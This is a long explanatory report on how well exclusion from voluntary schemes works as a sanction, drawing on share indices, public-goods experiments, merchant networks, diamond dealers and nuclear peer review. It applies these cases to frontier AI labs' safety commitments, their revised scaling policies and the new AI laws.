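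Kappou and Oikonomou (2016), in *Is there a gold social seal?*, studied the MSCI KLD 400, one of the oldest American social indices, from 1990 to 2010. They excluded firms removed because of a merger or bankruptcy, which left 77 removals. On the day of removal, these firms' shares fell by 0.69% more than the market's movement would predict. The gap was about 1.6% after three weeks, which could be chance, and 14% after six months, which was highly statistically significant. Shares of firms that joined the index showed no measurable gain.

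The 14% is probably too large to be the effect of removal from the index. The fund that tracked the index held only about $175 million, so its sales could hardly have moved the prices of large companies for six months. The removed firms' earnings per share also deteriorated afterwards. The index company removes firms whose social record has worsened, and a firm with safety problems or labour disputes may be heading for lower profits whether or not it belongs to an index. The small fall on the day itself is better evidence of how investors reacted to the removal.

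Earlier studies of American indices, summarised by Kappou and Oikonomou, found that share prices fell by between 1.5% and 3% in the short term after a firm was removed. Studies of the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index found smaller effects. *Do Stock Investors Value Corporate Sustainability?* (2011) found that removal lowered the share prices of American firms, but only temporarily. *Do investors actually value sustainability?* (Hawn, Chatterji and Mitchell, 2018) compared firms on the index with similar firms outside it, across 27 countries and 17 years, and found that joining or leaving had small or insignificant effects. *Do Investors Actually Value Sustainability Indices?* repeated the analysis and found no effect on share prices, although more financial analysts followed firms that joined.

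The research by Hawn and colleagues deserves the most weight because it compares firms with similar ones, which removes some of the differences that could explain the share price falls in other studies. Investors lose little by holding a share that has left an ethical index, unless their fund's rules forbid it. Other investors can buy the shares that those funds sell.

Firms have responded to the threat of removal. In 2002 the index company FTSE raised the environmental requirements of its FTSE4Good index. *Change For Good*, by Mackenzie, Rees and Rodionova, examined 1,046 companies, 388 of which could have lost their place under the new requirements. FTSE contacted many of them to explain what they had to do. Rodionova's *Engaging on corporate social responsibility* found that FTSE's involvement doubled the probability that a company would meet the requirements within three years, and that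 both the threat and the conversations contributed.

A more recent round followed the same course. Investment Week's *208 FTSE4Good firms at risk of expulsion* reports that the index company gave 208 firms 12 months to improve their climate performance. The company eventually removed 34, according to Mayer Brown's *Climate performance* (2023). If all 34 were among the 208, about five in six of the warned firms kept their place. Some may have qualified by disclosing more, without cutting their emissions.

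The threat of losing a badge can still work when investors barely notice the loss, if the required changes are small. FTSE4Good's 2002 requirements concerned how companies managed environmental matters, which a large firm can often improve at modest cost. Managers may also dislike a public removal more than shareholders do. The FTSE4Good results therefore don't show that the same threat could make a company close a profitable plant.

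### What makes a loss expensive

IOI's loss was costly because its customers had decided in advance what they would do if a supplier lost the badge. Most investors who held shares in ethical indices had no such rule, and the customers of many Portuguese firms had apparently stopped asking for ISO 9001. A badge may earn a small premium when customers like it, but when their purchasing rules require it, a firm without it can lose the sale entirely. The premium is therefore a poor guide to the cost of exclusion, as IOI's manager found.

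The threat of losing a voluntary badge puts pressure on a firm only if its buyers can switch to another certified supplier and the firm cannot get a different badge. Mackerel buyers could not switch because there was no certified alternative in the same waters. Resolute, the Canadian paper company, still had a rival label when it lost some of its FSC certificates.

Publicity also has an effect, but it seems to be weaker than that of a purchasing rule. Investors who read that a company has missed a target have to decide how much the news matters, and judging by the share indices, they often decide it matters very little. A buyer whose policy requires the badge has already decided that losing it matters, and has to explain itself to campaigners if it ignores the policy.

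A scheme could therefore strengthen its sanction more by persuading a few large buyers to require the badge in their contracts than by persuading many shoppers to recognise the logo. It would also become more dependent on those buyers. If they relaxed their policies, as a supermarket might when an entire fishery loses its label, the scheme could keep suspending firms at the same rate, but each suspension would cost the firm much less.

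## Where has exclusion been a strong sanction, and why?

IOI lost several large customers along with its badge, but in a few settings people who are excluded lose almost all their income. Economists have created such settings in the laboratory, and historians and lawyers have studied merchants who may have traded under similar conditions.

### Voting out free riders

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 students played a *public goods game*, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by keeping the money. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to put into a shared account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every player, so it was worth $3.20 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who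 gave it. If all 16 gave everything, each earned $32, but a player who gave nothing while the other 15 gave everything earned $40.

In one version of the game, players could see what the others gave but could do nothing about it. In another, they voted after every round except the last on whether to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player spent the remaining rounds in a second group, where players received only 5 dollars a round and could not vote. The second group was always too small for contributing to be profitable, so most of its members soon gave nothing and earned about 5 dollars a round. Players in a fully cooperating main group earned about 30.

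The table shows average contributions as a share of what players received. With expulsion, it counts only players still in the main group.

| Version | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in round 3, 8% in round 15 |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | About 98% in round 12 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90% to 94% until round 14 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in rounds 10 to 13 |

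On average, the groups expelled between about one and five of the 16 players, depending on the version. Everyone they expelled was the lowest contributor or close to it. Players who received some votes, but too few for expulsion, usually gave more in the next round. Average earnings were higher in every game with expulsion than in any game without it, even counting the expelled players.

The payoffs explain why the threat was so effective. A player who gives nothing while everyone else gives everything gains 8 in that round, but if expelled, loses about 27 in each later round of full cooperation. With ten such rounds left, a 3% chance of expulsion would be enough to make cheating once unprofitable, but with one round left, the chance would have to be about 30%.

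Contributions fell sharply in the last round, which no vote followed. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that players had contributed mainly out of fear of expulsion, and that relying on this fear had kept them from learning to trust one another. Cooperation falls much less at the end of experiments in which players can talk to each other. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote on expulsion only after round 5. In one version they knew they could also vote on punishment after round 10, and this second threat raised contributions before that vote.

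Expelling a player cost the others a little money. Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid about one US cent, and the group lost the expelled player's future contributions, which were usually above zero. If all the players had cared only about money, and had known this about one another, nobody would have voted to expel and the threat would have been empty. It worked because some people will pay to punish free riders. The board of a trade association may be less willing to expel a large member if that means losing the member's dues.

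In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) put 96 students in Bonn into groups of six, so each expulsion also hurt the group by removing a sixth of its potential contributions. Expelled players kept their 10 tokens a round but received nothing from the shared account, while members of a full, cooperating group could earn 36. After the first few rounds, the remaining players gave more than 80% of their tokens. Counting expelled players as giving nothing, the average was still around 70%, well above the level without expulsion.

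These groups expelled 33 of the 96 players in ten rounds, nine of them in the first round. Losing a third of an industry's firms this way would hardly be a success, even if the rest behaved well. Average earnings still rose, however. The published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), reports a significant increase in contributions in all but the first and last rounds.

Exclusion was easier in both experiments than it is in a real scheme. Players saw exactly what everyone had given without paying an auditor, and nobody could sue, resign or join a rival group.

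### Merchants who relied on reputation

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Cairo might ask an agent in Palermo to sell his goods, and the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that the threat of losing work with the whole community kept such agents honest. If an agent cheated one merchant, others who had never dealt with him would also refuse to hire him.

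Greif's theory explains why merchants would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated another merchant, even if they felt no loyalty to the victim. An agent with good prospects of future work has a lot to lose by stealing, so a merchant can keep him honest for modest pay. An agent whom nobody else will hire would need higher pay to stay honest, so it is cheaper to hire someone with a clean record. Known cheats also had no protection, because an agent who cheated one did not count as dishonest.

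Greif's best-known example is Abun ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Abun complained in a letter that a correspondent was ashamed to hear from him.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie dispute almost every part of this account. They point out that the Maghribis formed legal partnerships, took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes turned to Muslim judges or the sultan's officials. Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make debtors pay. In the published version, they accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but they find no evidence of an exclusive coalition with a clear membership.

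Greif replies that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. In the sources his critics cite, he counts only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He also argues that they misread Abun's letter, because the "court" where someone had heard the accusation was a *majlis*, a word for any hall where people gathered.

The count of four is not a reliable guide to how often the traders sued, because most of the evidence comes from a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue where people left old papers without a system. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, even his critics concluded in 2012 that the evidence was too thin to show how much the traders relied on the law. Both sides now agree that reputation and courts each played some part. The Maghribis are therefore reasonable evidence that a community can punish a cheat by refusing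 to deal with him, though weak evidence that this works without courts.

Abun's case also shows how exclusion can go wrong. Goldberg, a historian whom both sides cite, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or adding associates. If the accusation was false, the community damaged an honest trader's business. Edwards and Ogilvie note that group punishment requires news that is accurate as well as fast.

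### Judges who kept merchants informed

At the fairs of medieval Europe, a merchant might buy cloth from someone he would never meet again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that a bad reputation can still deter cheating if the cheat's next trading partner knows about it.

Suppose an honest exchange earns each merchant 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns 3, and the partner loses 2. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Under the rule that Milgrom and colleagues analyse, the next merchant to meet the cheat may cheat him as punishment. To clear his record, the cheat must trade honestly anyway. Cheating therefore earns him an extra 2 today but costs him 3 at his next trade, where he loses 2 instead of earning 1. He does at least as well by staying honest if he values a gain at the next trade at two-thirds or more of the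 same gain today. This holds even if he never meets his victim again.

Information is the weak point of a boycott, because telling every merchant at a large fair about every dispute would have cost too much. In the model, a judge keeps the records, and merchants pay to ask him about a partner before they trade. A merchant who does not ask cannot bring a dispute to the judge later, so each merchant has a selfish reason to check his partners' records. These checks make a boycott possible. The judge needs no police, because a merchant who ignores his judgment will find it hard to trade.

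Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the most famous of these fairs, held in the French county of Champagne. If so, the fairs do not show that private exclusion was enough to support long-distance trade. The model still gives each buyer a reason to look up a supplier's record before every deal, which many badge schemes fail to do.

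### A photograph on the wall

The evidence on diamond dealers is more recent and more detailed. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. Members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds that entered the United States. Dealers often sold valuable stones on 30 or 60 days' credit and sealed the deal with a handshake and a Yiddish phrase, so a dealer whom nobody trusted would struggle to stay in business.

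Members of the diamond club had to bring their disputes to its own arbitrators. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the matter secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his photograph on its wall and informed the other members of a world federation of 20 diamond exchanges. Those exchanges had agreed to enforce one another's judgments, so he could not move to Antwerp or Tel Aviv and start again.

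Because membership was worth so much, the arbitrators could also impose large penalties other than exclusion. They ordered one dealer, who had falsely accused another of stealing a stone, to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity. They suspended members more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue the club. Expelled dealers could reapply after two years, but the club did not routinely readmit them.

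The club did not rely on exclusion alone. A New York court could turn an arbitration award into an enforceable judgment, although winners rarely needed one. A rabbinical court could ban an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community, and he would then lose friends and standing as well as trade.

Exclusion failed when the club used it for a purpose that others in the market did not share. In the early 1980s, the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for telling the press that the trade had no ethics. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his weekly list of diamond prices. Rapaport had not broken any contracts, so the club could not drive him out of the industry. He challenged the expulsion in court, settled, returned to the club and later became one of its arbitrators. His price list became standard in the trade.

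A diamond dealer about to retire no longer needs the club, so he might be tempted to cheat on his last sale. The same problem ended cooperation in the laboratory. Richman, in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, argues that family reputations remove this temptation, because a dealer who cheats damages the name his children will inherit.

The system has since weakened. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman, 2017) describes how diamond dealers lost trust in one another and confidence in the industry's arbitration. Richman's earlier *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes cheaper competitors in India, outside scrutiny of a secretive trade, and the decision of De Beers, the largest supplier, to sell directly to consumers. If people can make a living in diamonds without the traditional network, exclusion from it becomes less frightening.

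In each of these accounts, exclusion took away most of a person's livelihood, members expected to trade with one another again, and news of misconduct spread quickly. The members were also one another's customers, lenders and suppliers, so when they excluded someone, they withdrew their own business. Most scheme owners can withdraw only a logo, and the effect depends on whether the excluded firm's customers care about it.

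### Nuclear plants and closed-door ratings

The American nuclear industry built a stronger system than the chemical industry's from a similar starting point. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. As Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the companies believed another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

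The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of inspectors, including experienced staff from other companies, to each plant every couple of years and gives the plant an unpublished rating. At a private yearly meeting, INPO's president shows the industry's chief executives the ratings, company by company. An executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among colleagues who know that an accident at his plant could ruin them. In the first years of Responsible Care, by contrast, the American chemical manufacturers' association did not know which of its members were lagging.

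Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities also have financial and legal reasons to cooperate with INPO. Their jointly owned insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a company that lost its INPO membership could have trouble meeting a legal requirement for running its plant. INPO can also report an uncooperative company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox, in their study of Responsible Care, say that INPO had used this power twice.

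INPO's sanctions involve much more than exclusion. Expulsion would matter mainly because of what an insurer and a regulator would do next, and the milder penalties are also stronger because of them. An executive who ignores a bad rating knows that the regulator may find the same problems.

Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change its management, and the company's president and chairman soon left. Rees treats the episode as a turning point in INPO's authority, but INPO got its way only after the government had closed the plant.

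Safety improved while INPO was at work. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because every company with a nuclear plant belonged to it, so researchers could not compare members with non-members as they had for Responsible Care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules on training and emergency procedures in the same years.

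Companies also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. Better management could have raised both output and safety, and INPO may have mostly helped companies learn from one another. Many of INPO's staff had served in the nuclear navy and brought its demanding professional standards. Rees gives these shared standards much of the credit, alongside peer pressure.

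INPO probably deserves some credit, because it gave executives comparisons they could not get elsewhere and had ways to pressure laggards. But nobody has shown how large its effect was, and the system has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the regulator had been inspecting the plant for years.

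INPO also benefited because, unlike companies in many industries, most of its early members were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. They could share information about their failures without helping a rival, and when INPO put pressure on one member, the others were less likely to be accused of ganging up on a competitor.

### When exclusion is strong

These cases suggest seven conditions under which exclusion is a strong sanction. The last column of the table shows which ones a voluntary scheme can meet without help from buyers, insurers or the state.

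| Condition | Example | Can a scheme meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion takes away most of what a member earns | Expelled players' income fell from about 30 to 5 a round | No, unless members are one another's main customers |
| The excluded member has no good alternative | Twenty diamond exchanges enforced one another's judgments | Rarely, since it needs rival schemes or buyers to cooperate |
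| Members expect to need one another for years | Diamond dealers passed their reputations on to their children | Partly, through regular renewal |
| The people who matter learn of a breach quickly and accurately | The club posted defaulters' photographs | Largely, if members accept surprise checks and publicity |
| Excluding someone costs the group little | A successful vote cost each voter about one US cent | Partly, with secure funding and independent decisions |
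| Those who impose the loss agree that the conduct was wrong | Dealers shunned defaulters but kept trading with Rapaport | Partly, with a standard that outsiders respect |
| Members get a warning and a chance to improve | Players gave more after receiving a few votes | Yes |

A scheme has most control over detection, publicity and warnings, though it may choose not to use it, as when the chemical distributors expelled members secretly. It has least control over how much a firm loses by being excluded. An industry can sometimes create a valuable benefit for its members, as the nuclear companies did with their joint insurer, but federal rules made that insurance harder to do without.

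In the formula for the enforceable cost, the first two conditions determine what the badge is worth, while the conditions that a scheme can meet mostly raise the chance that a cheat loses it. If the badge is worth 10 a year to a patient firm, a scheme that expels every cheat within a year can enforce a standard that costs up to 9 a year. If buyers' insistence makes the badge worth 100 a year, a scheme that expels only one cheat in ten each year can enforce a standard that costs up to 47.

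## What can a frontier lab lose by breaking a voluntary safety commitment?

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 these labs have made safety promises to several governments and to one another. Many have also published a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. The table covers the arrangements in force in late 2026. A model's "weights" are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

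| Arrangement | What a lab promises | Who checks | Can anyone remove a lab, and has anyone? | What removal would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight things, including testing models and guarding their weights | Nobody | No procedure and no removals | Bad press |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To publish a safety framework and keep risks within limits it sets itself | Nobody in particular | No procedure and no known removals | Bad press |
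| Frontier Model Forum membership | To have safety reviews, support research and pay fees | The Forum, on entry | No published procedure and no known removals | Workshops and information shared among labs |
| EU code of practice | To document its models, respect copyright and manage severe risks | The EU's AI Office | No published procedure, though eight small firms vanished from the list in 2026 | More paperwork and more requests for access to models |
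| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | To run a documented system for managing AI | A certification body that the lab pays | Yes, but no known case at a frontier lab | Customers who require the certificate |
| The lab's own safety framework | Whatever the lab has written | Mostly the lab | There is no badge to remove, and the lab can rewrite the text | Depends on the law |

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can do.

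Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies had kept these promises. They took 30 specific actions from the text of the commitments and gave each company one point for every action it had taken, according to its own publications up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Scores were especially low for securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and all 16 together earned about eight of 48 possible points.

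A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing security details might help a thief. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off. But Wang and colleagues accepted the companies' own accounts as evidence, so some scores may be too high. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, because a lab might have tested its models anyway.

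The wording also makes breaches hard to establish. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any released by then, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that never built such a model could do very little and still keep its promise.

No one had the job of monitoring the White House commitments. The administration that obtained them left office in January 2025, and its successor rescinded the related executive order but did not cancel the commitments. They are therefore a badge that no one actively administers.

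At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* summarises. The next month, Britain and South Korea held another summit and obtained new commitments from the leading labs.

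Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the French lab Mistral. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, defining the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists three outcomes that the companies are expected to achieve, none of which involves a penalty.

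Some signatories missed the deadline by a long way. In December 2025, when 20 companies had signed, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a draft to Paris, promised to finish it within three months and was more than three months late. Z.ai and Mistral still had no full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

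In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one change to the list of signatories, the addition of more organisations in February 2025.

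### A club of six labs and a certificate for procedures

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the trade associations that run Responsible Care and the chemical distributors' programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Applicants must prove that they can build or deploy frontier models, and they must commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, they must also show that their safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

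That condition is easy to keep meeting, because a lab that has dropped a firm promise to pause can still truthfully say that a review might delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum publishes conditions for joining but no procedure for expelling a member that stops meeting them. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it through their representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board with one person from each of the six member companies. Expelling one company would cost the Forum about a sixth of its fee income, if all members pay the same, and the other five would be acting against a direct competitor.

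An expelled lab would lose access to joint work on biological risks, cyberattacks and model security. It would keep its customers and could still read the Forum's public reports. It would not lose lobbying support either, because the Forum does not lobby.

The Forum's members seem more careful than other companies, or at least more open. They took the top six places in the study of the White House commitments, each scoring at least 60%. The Forum's entry conditions may have kept weaker companies out. But the six are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports, and four of them founded the Forum in the same month they signed the commitments. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three of them now also plan an industry standards body.

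ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the only arrangement in the table with the usual certification process. An independent auditor checks a company's system for managing AI, returns every year and can withdraw the certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. Like ISO 14001, the standard covers procedures, such as assigning responsibility and assessing a system's effects on people, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A lab could therefore release a model that violates the lab's own safety framework and keep its certificate, as long as it followed its documented procedures.

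### Labs that rewrite their own frameworks

A lab that finds its safety framework too demanding can change it instead of breaking it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a complete rewrite that dropped this promise (Anthropic, 2026).

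Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of other labs from recommendations that it thinks the whole industry should follow, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

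Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must wait until it can, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match their precautions before it continues.

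The second promise is weak because it depends on other labs' safeguards. If four labs adopt it and three have excellent safeguards but the fourth has none, the condition fails and the promise binds nobody. If all four wait for evidence about the others, each can keep its promise while none has adequate safeguards. Anthropic says it would also consider pausing in other cases, but it states this as an intention, not a promise. The Future of Life Institute found the same difficulty in recent calls by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive for an option to slow down. Each would act only if labs in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

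Anthropic also decides when a model counts as highly capable. Its definition covers models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has revised this definition twice since February. The July revision clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. That is believable, but the company is under commercial pressure, and the definition it chooses determines when it must stop.

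Earlier changes also came when the rules were about to apply. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model's weights. The company argued that such theft had little to do with the dangers the standard addressed. Two weeks before the rewrite, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its updates page that its new model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

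On the same page, Anthropic discloses breaches that a company with something to hide might have left out. In October 2024 it reported several small breaches of its policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It judged that the breaches had posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The change may well have produced better tests, but it also shows that a firm that owns its standard can respond to a breach by relaxing the standard.

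Anthropic's framework now requires more outside checking than before. About once a year, another organisation must review whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its models are safe. Outside experts must also review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A trust meant to represent the public interest must approve the reviewers. This is better than the usual arrangement in forest certification, because someone other than the company's managers has a say in who checks it. However, the reviewers can only publish their opinion. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether to go ahead, and the board can change the policy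 after consulting the trust.

Other labs had made their promises conditional earlier. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind had written in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

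The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. It adds that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a release, and that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

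The labs' argument about competition has some merit, because one lab pausing alone might achieve little. But competition was an obvious possibility when they made their promises. If a commitment holds only until competitors get close, outsiders should value it much less from the start.

### Who reacted?

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments by changing its policy, and that some concluded no lab's promises were worth anything. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the criticism of all four labs to a wider audience in July. Nobody seems to have measured whether customers or investors responded. Anthropic was not publicly traded in February 2026, so researchers cannot repeat the tests they ran on companies that missed emissions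 targets.

The AI Safety Index is one measure of reputation. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table also shows whether each company signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
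| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Not graded | F |

Anthropic dropped its main promise between the two editions, and the institute urged it to reverse the change. Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same, and it remained in first place. Dropping one promise can have little effect on an average over many indicators, and the other labs had also backed away from their promises. A company that cares about its rank therefore has little to lose by breaking one promise when its competitors do the same.

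Whether a company signed does not predict its grade well. The three highest-ranked companies signed both texts, but so did Mistral, which came last. The four full signatories of the EU code average 1.8 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and the four companies that signed no part of it average 0.9. Part of that difference arises because signing earns credit in the index.

The index has other limitations. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The panel members chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. The findings about revised frameworks are more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

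Labs have sometimes lost staff after breaking a commitment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future AI systems much more capable than people. The team reportedly never received that much. Its two leaders resigned in May 2024, one complaining publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. A lab that competes for scarce researchers has reason to worry about such departures, but OpenAI did not restore the promise.

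Governments have punished labs for reasons other than breaking a voluntary commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute's report, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a contract with the US Department of Defense. No lab is known to have suffered a comparable loss for dropping a limit of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also ordered the suspension of Anthropic's newly released model Fable 5 under export-control rules, citing national security. It could do this without a breach of any voluntary commitment.

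### What the law now requires

The law now requires some of what the labs once promised voluntarily. GovAI, a research organisation, describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies to frontier labs | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
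| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Similar to California's | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most advanced models |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

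SB 53's strictest duties cover developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For any of these companies, a single fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because outsiders can rarely see what happens inside a lab.

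The European fine rises with a company's turnover. It exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and a lab with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the AI Office can also demand documents, examine models, order a lab to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or later, but it did not change the rules for general-purpose models.

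It is uncertain how strictly the AI Office will use these powers. It prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office will probably need help from insiders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for lab employees and another for companies that build products on the labs' models.

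### A voluntary badge beside a compulsory law

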